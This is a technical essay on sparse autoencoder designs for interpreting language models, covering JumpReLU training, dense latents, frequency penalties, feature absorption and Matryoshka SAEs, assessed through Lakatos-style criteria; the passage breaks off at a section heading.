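The TopK SAE does without the L1 penalty by fixing how many latents are active on each token. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept a penalty but applied it to the number of active latents, which researchers had wanted to control from the start. Gradient descent cannot normally optimize such a penalty, and much of their paper, *Jumping Ahead*, explains a way round this. The resulting JumpReLU SAE reconstructed activations slightly better than the alternatives. As a side effect, a few of its latents fire on a large share of tokens, as also happens in TopK SAEs. Researchers have since disagreed about whether these latents are a defect.

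### A threshold for each latent

The JumpReLU encoder computes a score $\pi_i$ for each latent as the original SAE does, then compares it with a positive threshold $\theta_i$ that the SAE learns separately for each latent:

$$\pi = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z_i = \pi_i\,\mathbb{1}[\pi_i > \theta_i]$$

JumpReLU leaves a score above its threshold unchanged and sets any other score to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a score of 0.88 gives an activation of 0 and a score of 0.92 gives 0.92. A ReLU with its bias lowered by 0.9 would also block the weaker score, but it would shrink the stronger one to 0.02.

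The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents, so a latent with an activation of 5 adds as much to the penalty as one with an activation of 1. In the one-latent case used earlier to derive shrinkage, the loss for a feature of strength $c$ is $c^2$ if the latent stays off and $\lambda$ if it fires with the correct activation, so the latent should fire when $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 5 gets an activation of 5, where the L1 penalty would have produced 4.5. Features weaker than $\sqrt{\lambda}$ still disappear.

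### Training through a step

The threshold appears in the loss only inside step functions. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.901 changes nothing unless some score lies between those two values, so on almost any single input the slope is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the slope of the average loss is generally not zero, because over many inputs some scores always lie close to the threshold. They derived it exactly:

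$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

In this formula, $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of its scores at the threshold. The expectation, taken only over inputs whose score equals the threshold, measures how much worse reconstruction would be if the latent were inactive on them. Making it inactive would also remove the penalty $\lambda$.

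A batch of data rarely contains a score exactly at the threshold, so the training procedure uses scores near it. It replaces the missing slopes with invented ones:

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{1}[\pi_i > \theta_i]}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

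The function $K$ is 1 inside a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold and 0 outside it. The SAE computes its output with the true step and uses the substitute slopes only for training, a method called a straight-through estimator. Each input inside the window contributes $\big(2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) - \lambda\big)/\varepsilon$ to the gradient with respect to $\theta_i$.

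In the one-latent case with $\lambda = 1$, a threshold of 0.9 and a window of width 0.1, suppose a batch has two inputs with scores of 0.88 and 0.92. On the first input the latent is off and leaves an error of 0.88, so this input contributes $(2 \times 0.9 \times 0.88 - 1)/0.1$, or about 5.8, to the slope. On the second the reconstruction is perfect and the contribution is −10. The average slope is about −2.1, so the loss falls as the threshold rises, and training raises the threshold towards $\sqrt{\lambda} = 1$.

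A narrow window catches few inputs, which makes the estimate noisy, while a wide one makes it biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a width of 0.001 after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of one. They also showed that averaging these contributions over a batch amounts to kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a probability density from a sample. The penalty trains only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn only to reconstruct the input, as in a TopK SAE.

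This account of why the estimator works implies that the window's exact shape should matter little, since the window only serves to estimate a density. Three other common shapes gave similar curves of fidelity against sparsity. The account also implies that the method should work for other penalties that contain steps. To test this, the team replaced the penalty with $\lambda\,(\lVert z \rVert_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, which pushes the number of active latents towards a chosen target. The trained SAEs had L0 values close to their targets and about the same fidelity as before.

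### The comparison on Gemma 2

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They covered the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31, and trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens. They measured fidelity mainly by how much a reconstruction worsened the language model's predictions. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently worsened predictions less than gated SAEs did, and they matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. The team called JumpReLU "a mild improvement". It also takes less compute to train, because it needs only one pass through the SAE per step and no sorting of latents.

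JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss, whereas about 40% of the latents in the original gated design were dead at layer 20. The need for such measures may depend on the training recipe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their JumpReLU SAEs with a 2025 recipe from Tom Conerly and colleagues, which adds a small penalty to revive dead latents.

*Jumping Ahead* also reports two interpretability studies. In the first, five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs without knowing which design each came from, and judged whether each latent was mostly monosemantic. The three designs got similar ratings. In the second, Google's Gemini Flash model described 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and used the descriptions to predict the latents' activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated ones, but scores varied far more within each design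 than between designs. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, so the scores do not measure how well the descriptions apply to new text. An SAE with random weights scored much worse than the trained ones, though clearly above zero.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) criticises the JumpReLU design because researchers cannot set L0 directly and must tune $\lambda$ instead, which takes extra work. It adds that the original evaluation chose the SAEs closest to a desired L0, so the SAEs it compared differed significantly in sparsity. The penalty with a target L0 resolves much of the first complaint. The second does not affect the main curves, which plot each SAE at its own L0, but it weakens the human study, which used the SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150.

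A mild improvement was enough for JumpReLU SAEs to be widely adopted. The Gemma Scope collection of public SAEs uses JumpReLU. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains SAEs on the Qwen3 models, still chooses it as the main method because of a slight advantage over gated and TopK SAEs.

### Latents that fire on a tenth of all tokens

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more high-frequency latents, also called dense latents, than gated SAEs did. These latents fire on over 10% of tokens. Even in the least sparse SAEs, they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most about 80 of 131,000 latents. They matter more than this share suggests, because 80 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens would supply eight active latents on an average token, in SAEs whose L0 was often below 100. High-frequency latents also tended to be harder to interpret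 than other latents, especially at high L0.

At a lower cutoff of 1%, the contrast disappeared, and gated SAEs sometimes had more high-frequency latents than JumpReLU SAEs. At an L0 of about 70, the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had a small, separate cluster of very frequent latents. The gated SAEs lacked this cluster but had a surplus of latents that fired on 1% to 10% of tokens.

The effect was not entirely new. Anthropic's Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly had reported in June 2024 that TopK SAEs have more high-frequency latents than gated ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not design JumpReLU to produce this effect. They listed it as a limitation and expected that a change to the loss could remove it. In a footnote, they added that without these latents JumpReLU might fall back to the gated SAE's curve, in which case its advantage over gated SAEs would come from allowing high-frequency latents.

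### A penalty on frequency

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of the same DeepMind team, reported trying such a change in an informal progress update. In the same update they lowered the priority of SAE research, citing several negative results from their own and other groups' work, including that SAEs did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful requests.

They began with a diagnosis. Let $\hat{\omega}_i$ be the share of inputs in a batch on which latent $i$ fires. Averaged over the batch, the L0 penalty is $\lambda \sum_i \hat{\omega}_i$, so it depends on the total of the firing frequencies and not on how they are spread across latents. If a dense latent reduces the reconstruction error, the penalty does little to prevent it, provided other latents fire less. The team therefore added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

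$$\lambda \sum_i \hat{\omega}_i \left(1 + \frac{\hat{\omega}_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The constant $\omega_0$ sets the frequency at which the new term begins to dominate. Under the L0 penalty, one latent that fires on 20% of tokens adds $0.2\lambda$ to the loss, the same as a hundred latents together that each fire on 0.2%. With the new term and $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the single latent adds $0.6\lambda$, while the hundred together add about $0.204\lambda$. The team kept the ordinary L0 term because a purely squared penalty is too weak on rare latents and pushes all the frequencies towards the average.

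They tested the penalty with $\omega_0$ set to 0.1 and 0.01, again with about 131,000 latents, on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty suppressed the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the distribution almost unchanged, particularly at 0.1. Reconstruction at a given L0 got slightly worse but still compared favourably with TopK and gated SAEs. At this one layer, JumpReLU therefore kept its lead without the high-frequency latents, contrary to the worry in the 2024 footnote.

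The interpretability results were less clear. Averaged equally over latents, the automated scores showed no consistent pattern, though the JumpReLU variants did slightly worse than gated and TopK SAEs. Smith and colleagues preferred to weight each latent's score by how often it fires. They argued that an SAE could use a few dense latents to copy the whole activation and fill the rest of its dictionary with detectors for particular word pairs. Such an SAE would score very well on an equal average while explaining almost nothing about a typical token. On the weighted scores, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU SAEs, though gated SAEs looked best at low L0. With the new penalty, interpretability also began to rise with L0 beyond a certain point, which the team could not explain well.

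The weighted score was a reasonable choice, but it is not independent evidence for the penalty. It gives the most weight to latents that fire often, which are the ones the penalty removes when they are hard to interpret. A test on steering or probing would have been more informative, but the team had not done one extensively. They also doubted whether high-frequency latents should be removed, since some might represent directions that the language model uses. And the penalty might only split each high-frequency latent into several that fire less often but are just as hard to interpret, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". They noted that gated SAEs might already be doing this, which would fit the surplus of moderately frequent latents in these SAEs.

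### Evidence that dense latents are real

Three months later Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), including Rajamanoharan, argued in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these latents track real properties of the model. They first tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and trained new SAEs on what remained. The new SAEs learned almost no dense latents. When the researchers instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

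This experiment rules out the explanation that SAE training produces a certain number of dense latents whatever the data. It does not rule out the DeepMind diagnosis that dense latents form wherever they help reconstruction enough, because removing the directions where they help would also prevent them under that diagnosis. Dense latents could depend on both the data and the penalty. The activations may contain directions that are nearly always in use, while the penalty determines whether the SAE represents such a direction with one dense latent or several rarer ones.

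Many of the dense latents also came in pairs with nearly opposite encoder rows and nearly opposite decoder columns. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other, multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder rows by that of their decoder columns, and took the largest product as the latent's score. For two opposite latents, both similarities are near −1, so the score is near 1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. The pattern held in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

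The strongest evidence that the language model uses some of these directions comes from interventions on the model. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 in size |
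| Context-binding | The topic of the current passage, which differs from text to text | Pushing the activation along the direction shifts the model's continuation towards that topic |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Removing some of them changes how certain the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
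| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | The word class predicts firing moderately well in early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Alignment with that direction, mostly without a clear meaning |

The nullspace latents are the best example of dense latents that have a function. At layer 25 they made up about 0.4% of the dictionary but 40% of its dense latents. Removing one pair of them lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the model's final rescaling of its activations. This suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through the direction this pair represents, a mechanism that earlier work on neurons had already described.

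The evidence on context-binding latents is more ambiguous. A language model judged whether each steered continuation resembled text on which the latent had fired. The judge could not decide in 2–5% of cases for the best-performing pairs when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. A latent whose meaning seems to change with each text might be a register for the current topic, as Sun and colleagues suggest, but it could also stand for something general that nobody has managed to describe.

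The title overstates the study's findings. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even real dense features may not match individual latents, because latents that are nearly always active together can reconstruct the same activations in many different combinations.

### Can an unexpected side effect count as a success?

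Lakatos credited a theory with a novel fact only if the fact followed from the theory. The argument for JumpReLU was that an L1 penalty distorts activations, while an L0 penalty, which counts active latents, does not. Nobody deduced from this argument in 2024 that some latents would fire on a tenth of all tokens. The effect was an anomaly when it appeared, because SAEs rest on the assumption that features are sparse.

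One can try to deduce afterwards that JumpReLU SAEs would have high-frequency latents. The L1 penalty grows with a latent's activation, so it repeatedly penalizes a latent heavily if its feature is strong and present on most tokens. A penalty on the number of active latents treats strong and weak activations alike. Designs that replace L1 with this count should therefore recover dense features that L1 had suppressed, if language models have any. Worrall's rule allows this kind of support because nobody used dense latents to construct JumpReLU, and it doesn't matter when people noticed the connection.

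However, the argument depends on its last condition, and the evidence for that condition covers only some of the latents. The argument would also help the programme less than it helps JumpReLU, because if some features are present on a third of all tokens, the programme's core belief that features are sparse needs an exception. Sun and colleagues accept this implication and call for methods that can find non-sparse features.

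The diagnosis behind the frequency penalty explains why the L0 penalty permits dense latents, but not why gated SAEs, which use L1, have fewer of them. An average L1 penalty also depends on a total, the sum of the latents' mean activations, so it doesn't discourage an uneven spread of firing frequencies either.

The answers to the four questions differ sharply for the two changes:

| Question | JumpReLU SAE | Frequency penalty |
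|---|---|---|
| Which anomaly was known? | Shrinkage, and the poor match between the L1 penalty and the number of active latents | High-frequency latents that are often hard to interpret |
| What was the diagnosis? | L1 depends on the size of activations, and a ReLU cannot block weak scores without lowering strong ones | L0 depends only on average frequency, which leaves the contrast with gated SAEs unexplained |
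| What else followed? | The window's shape should hardly matter, and other penalties with steps should be trainable | JumpReLU might lose its lead over gated SAEs |
| What did tests show? | Both consequences held | The lead survived at one layer |

JumpReLU's confirmed predictions are about its training method. They make it a well-understood tool but don't show whether its latents match features, and the interpretability studies found little difference between SAE designs. In Lakatos's terms, JumpReLU was progressive as a theory of its gradient estimator, and otherwise it was a modest piece of engineering.

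The frequency penalty is closer to a patch. It is based on a partial diagnosis, so it is not plainly ad hoc in Smid's sense, but its main success was to remove the latents it was designed to remove. The concern in the footnote was about JumpReLU's advantage and did not come true, which supports JumpReLU more than it supports the penalty.

A reader of the update objected that the penalty lacked a principled definition. One of the penalty's designers answered that ad hoc training procedures often work well in machine learning, as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do. Sun and colleagues' results strengthen that doubt, because a penalty could break up a direction that the model uses and still improve the score. One could check this by training an SAE with the penalty on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and looking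 for the direction that controls the model's confidence. If a single pair of latents still represents the direction, the penalty has done no harm there, but if the direction is spread across dozens of rarer latents, the penalty has hidden a feature.

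## Feature absorption and its explanation

Routine training statistics can show shrinkage, dead latents and dense latents, but not feature absorption. Finding the cases a latent misses requires a list of every case it should cover. Chanin and colleagues used the task of naming a word's first letter, which provides such a list.

### The latent that missed "short"

The team gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a new word and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on these activations and tested it on held-out words. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for latents whose encoder rows pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Most letters had one or two obvious matches.

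No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. When L0 was low, the matching latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while at high L0 they fired on most of the right words but also on wrong ones.

The "starts with S" latent that missed "short" was one of the better ones, number 6510 in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents. It fired on "snake", "steam" and "soccer", but latent 1085 fired instead on "short". Latent 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

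Two interventions showed that the language model relied on this component. Setting latent 1085 to zero weakened the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than setting any other latent to zero did. After the researchers removed the S direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a metric with three steps:

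1. They find the main latents for a letter. They start with the latent that best predicts it and add others as long as each one clearly improves the prediction. A pair of latents for "l" and "L" therefore counts as ordinary feature splitting.
2. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. They estimate how much removing each active latent would weaken the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly in the probe's direction and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. For "short", the largest effect was above 6 and all the others were well below 0.5.

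The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will write the answer.

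Absorption rates were higher in sparser SAEs and in wider ones. They varied widely between letters, with no clear pattern across layers. The team also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs on Llama.

### Why the loss favours absorption

Let $p$ be the direction for a general feature, such as "starts with S", and $c$ the direction for a specific one, such as "short". Both have length one, they are perpendicular, and $c$ occurs only together with $p$. The SAE therefore sees two kinds of input, $p$ alone and $p + c$. It could learn one latent for each feature, or it could learn one latent along $p$ and another along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$:

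| Latents | Input | Active latents (L0) | Sum of activations (L1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $p$ and $c$ | $p + c$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | $p + c$ | 1 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ | 0 |

In the absorbing solution, the encoder row for the general latent is $p - c$. Its dot product is 1 with $p$ but 0 with $p + c$, so the latent does not activate when the specific feature is present. The encoder row for the other latent is $\sqrt{2}\,c$, which detects only the specific feature, but the latent's decoder direction adds both features. The two solutions use the same number of latents and reconstruct every input perfectly, so the absorbing solution has the lower loss because it is sparser, although its "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

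Penalizing the number of active latents instead of their L1 norm removes shrinkage but not absorption, because absorption also reduces that number. On $p + c$, absorption reduces the L1 penalty by 29% and the number of active latents by half. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption still lets it use one of its $k$ active latents for another feature, which improves the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that partial absorption lowers the L1 penalty. They varied $\delta$ from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption), setting the general latent's encoder row to $p - \delta c$ and the specific latent's decoder column to $c + \delta p$. Reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$, while the L1 penalty on $p + c$ falls as $2 - \delta$. Their proof lets the decoder column grow longer than one, which the original SAE does not allow. With columns of length one, the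 penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls as $\delta$ rises, from 2 to 1.41. They compared only solutions of this form and assumed perpendicular features of fixed strength.

### Testing the explanation in toy models

The original paper called absorption "likely a logical consequence" of rewarding sparsity. A follow-up post by the same team, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tested this on artificial data with four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features could occur only with the common one, absorption appeared. On inputs with both features, the common feature's latent did not fire, and the rare feature's latent fired at 1.42, close to the predicted $\sqrt{2}$. The L1 coefficient was only 0.00003. This fits the worked example,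 where absorption adds no reconstruction error and so lowers the total loss under any sparsity penalty above zero.

When the specific feature occurs alone, the combined latent fires at about 0.71 and leaves a squared error of 0.5, so absorption should depend on the strength of the penalty. The team let the specific feature occur alone 5% of the time and trained SAEs with two penalty coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.005, the general latent still fired on inputs with both features, though at 0.61 instead of 1. With a coefficient of 0.02, it did not fire on them, and the specific latent fired at 0.70 when its feature occurred alone.

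The team also varied the strength of the general feature. A combined latent can only add its two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent fired weakly to make up the difference, at 0.20 when its feature had strength 1 and at 0.10 when it had strength 0.9. It stopped firing when the strength was 0.75. The original metric misses this partial absorption because it only counts cases where the main latents do not fire at all.

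If the explanation is right, absorption should also occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE trained on twelve artificial features, two of which were a general feature and a specific case of it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) concludes that, in toy studies generally, ordinary SAEs usually learn the right directions in favourable conditions but fail through absorption and splitting when features form a hierarchy.

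The toy models also suggested a repair. Absorption leaves a mismatch between encoder and decoder, since one latent detects $c$ but adds $p + c$. The team therefore forced each latent to use the same direction for encoding and decoding. This removed absorption in the toy models, even with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was then no longer perfect. But SAEs trained this way on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to show absorption or something like it. *Broken Latents*, another follow-up, found that the repair also fails in toy models when the SAE has fewer latents than there are features.

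The repair had empirical content by Lakatos's standard because it predicted that absorption would disappear in a real language model, but the prediction failed. The failure does not refute the explanation of absorption, because an SAE with too few latents can mix features for other reasons. But it shows that the first toy models were too simple to predict which repairs would work, since they gave the SAE exactly one latent per feature.

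### A boundary for families of features

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tried to calculate when absorption becomes the cheaper solution. They consider a family such as "fruit", with members such as "apple" and "pear". The family has a shared direction $v$, and member $i$ has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. The directions $r_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ sets how much the members differ. An input with $k$ members present is the sum of their directions. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent, and the calculation compares two ways of representing the input:

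- With one latent per member, the SAE reconstructs the input perfectly and pays $\lambda k$.
- With a single latent along $v$, it pays $\lambda$ but loses everything that distinguishes the members, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The single latent is cheaper when $\lambda$ is above

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

If $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is 0.5 for two members and 0.33 for four, and it approaches 0.25 as $k$ grows.

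The formula follows from its assumptions, but it describes something different from what happened to "short". The general latent replaces the specific ones in the single-latent solution, whereas a specific latent replaced the general one in the first-letter task. The directions $v + \alpha r_i$ in the solution without absorption even have the same form as $p + c$, the combined direction in the worked example. When only one member is present, as when a token is a single word, the single-latent solution never has a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues state in an appendix that their theorem does not predict the kind of absorption Chanin's team measured.

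Their tests support the formula in artificial settings. The predicted boundary was within about 5% of the observed one in all 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$. This is a weak test because it only calculates the losses of the same two solutions on random samples, without training an SAE. Trained TopK SAEs came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 cases. The other four, all with families of 16, kept one latent for the shared direction and others for the members' differences.

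Zhang and colleagues wrote down their test on a real language model, Pythia-160m, in advance. They took 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and estimated each family's boundary. They then measured how often members of a family shared the same strongest latent. They expected families with a higher boundary to share it less often, so they required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, and a second test on the larger Pythia-410m gave +0.49.

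They attributed the wrong sign to family size, since in a small family any one latent gets a larger share of the members by chance. Correcting for this brought the correlations close to zero but not to the predicted negative value. The prediction that the dictionary's width should not matter also failed, and family size cannot explain this second failure.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the measure with one based on how well the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction compared with its members' directions. They chose the measure's details using the original families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them. This is better than a patch fitted to a failed test, because the new measure could have failed on the new families. But it needed a different definition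 of the shared direction at each layer, and the new families only repeat a relation the researchers had already used to choose the measure. Adding a family's shared direction also changed the model's predictions as much as adding a member's direction, so this intervention did not separate the two. The result supports a link between family structure and SAE dictionaries but does little to explain why a latent skips particular words.

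### Absorption in the earlier designs

Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs predate the discovery of absorption, so absorption scores are use-novel evidence about them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared these three designs with ReLU, BatchTopK, *p*-annealing and Matryoshka SAEs in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of eight measures. They trained all seven on the same data, at widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and over a wide range of L0. The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

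They also revised the absorption metric. Instead of removing latents, they measure how much of the probe's direction each one contributes to the reconstruction. If the main latents fall short of the full amount, the score for that word is the share that comes from other latents:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

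If the main latents contribute 3 units and other latents contribute 1, the score is 0.25. The score is zero for words where the main latents contribute enough. It covers partial absorption, works at every layer and allows several latents to share the absorbed direction. However, with the published settings, any latent that points even slightly towards the probe's direction counts as absorbing, however small its contribution. Shrinkage could therefore raise the score by making a main latent fall short on words where it fires correctly.

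All the other designs absorbed less than the ReLU SAE. Among the older ones, *p*-annealing consistently absorbed less than the gated SAE, although the gated SAE damaged the language model's predictions less. Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed with absorption in mind, absorbed the least. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and decreased as L0 rose. It also increased with width, up to a million latents, in the public Gemma Scope SAEs for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

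The older designs therefore pass this test, but only in comparison with the ReLU SAE. It is less clear that this result supports the diagnoses behind them. Lower absorption fits their designers' general claim that the L1 penalty distorts what an SAE learns, but nobody had deduced it from that claim. In the worked example, counting active latents also favours absorption at least as much as L1 does.

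The proof about partial absorption suggests a possible explanation. Under L1, each small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so gradient descent can reach it gradually. A penalty on the number of active latents gives no benefit until the general latent stops firing. The gated SAE's gate path still has an L1 penalty, which would fit its doing worse than *p*-annealing. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this idea. One could do so by training JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs on the toy data and checking how often each ends up with separate latents.

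All these scores come from the first-letter task, so they depend on the language model representing spelling well. The measures that rely on known concepts, including absorption, showed substantially different patterns on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think small models represent such concepts more weakly.

### The four questions for the diagnosis

The explanation of absorption is a claim about SAEs rather than a new design, but the four questions still apply. The known anomaly was that latents with an apparently clear meaning missed cases they should have covered. According to the diagnosis, when one feature occurs only together with another, the code is sparser if the specific feature's latent represents both. This explains why the gaps occur on particular words, so the diagnosis is not ad hoc in Smid's sense.

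The diagnosis also implied three things that one would not expect from the missing words alone. Features that occur independently should not absorb each other, the combined latent should fire at $\sqrt{2}$, and absorption should occur without an L1 penalty. Experiments confirmed all three. The first two are separate relations, so the diagnosis also meets Carrier's demand for a second fact.

The link between sparsity and absorption in real language models is weaker evidence for the explanation. The first paper reported the link and the explanation together, so the link may have helped suggest the explanation, and later measurements found the same link in more SAEs. The link could also have another cause, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features even when neither contains the other, and this mixing could raise the absorption score too.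 The toy experiments separate the two causes better, because absorption appeared there under a tiny penalty and only in the features that occurred together. The increase in absorption with width follows less directly from the explanation. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, such as the one for "short", but the explanation does not determine how many will form.

Nearly all the evidence from real language models concerns spelling. The diagnosis covers any hierarchy, including "pig" and "mammal" or "red" and "colour", and studying such pairs would test it more severely than scoring another SAE on first letters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a definition that applies to any of these pairs. It treats a concept as a set of inputs, and absorption occurs when the latent for a general concept does not activate on some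 of the inputs in a more specific one. Researchers would need reliable labels for both concepts, which they lack for the cases that matter most. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for deceptive behaviour, which could look reliable while missing some of the cases it should catch.

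## Matryoshka SAEs and feature hedging

Absorption lowers an ordinary SAE's loss because it reduces the number of active latents without adding reconstruction error. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) removes this advantage by changing the loss so that absorption does add error. The design is named after Russian nesting dolls. Noa Nabeshima, who shares first authorship with Bart Bussmann, had independently developed a version in late 2024. The design cut absorption sharply, but two months after the paper appeared, another team showed that it makes a different defect, feature hedging, worse.

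### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in a fixed order and has several nested levels, each made up of the first $m$ latents. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and Nabeshima's team used levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, so the last level is the whole dictionary. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of level sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the loss is

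$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The last term is the TopK design's auxiliary loss for dead latents. With a single level, the formula describes an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. A Matryoshka SAE computes its activations once and uses them at every level, so a latent that does not fire in the full reconstruction does not fire in the smaller ones.

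For this reason a general latent can't easily leave cases to a later one. In the earlier example of "starts with S" ($p$) and "short" ($c$), suppose the SAE has two levels and the inner one contains only the first latent, which points along $p$. The second latent points along $c$, or along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ if the SAE absorbs. On the input $p + c$ the two solutions compare as follows:

| Solution | First latent's activation | Error of inner level | Error of full SAE | Active latents |
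|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE has no inner level, so its training favors absorption. In the Matryoshka SAE, absorption adds 1 to the error, so the latent it saves has to reduce the error elsewhere by more than 1.

The protection against absorption works only if training places general latents earlier than specific ones. If a general and a specific latent first enter the dictionary at the same level, every reconstruction that can use one can also use the other, and the loss discourages absorption no more than in a standard SAE. There is some reason to expect training to place general latents early, because a small level reduces its error most by using latents that help on many inputs.

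Small levels should also discourage composite latents. If inputs combine ten colours with ten shapes, an SAE can represent them with 100 latents such as "red triangle", one active on each input, or with 20 latents for the separate colours and shapes, two active on each input. A level with only 20 latents available for these inputs cannot have one for each of the 100 combinations.

### Absorption, splitting and composition

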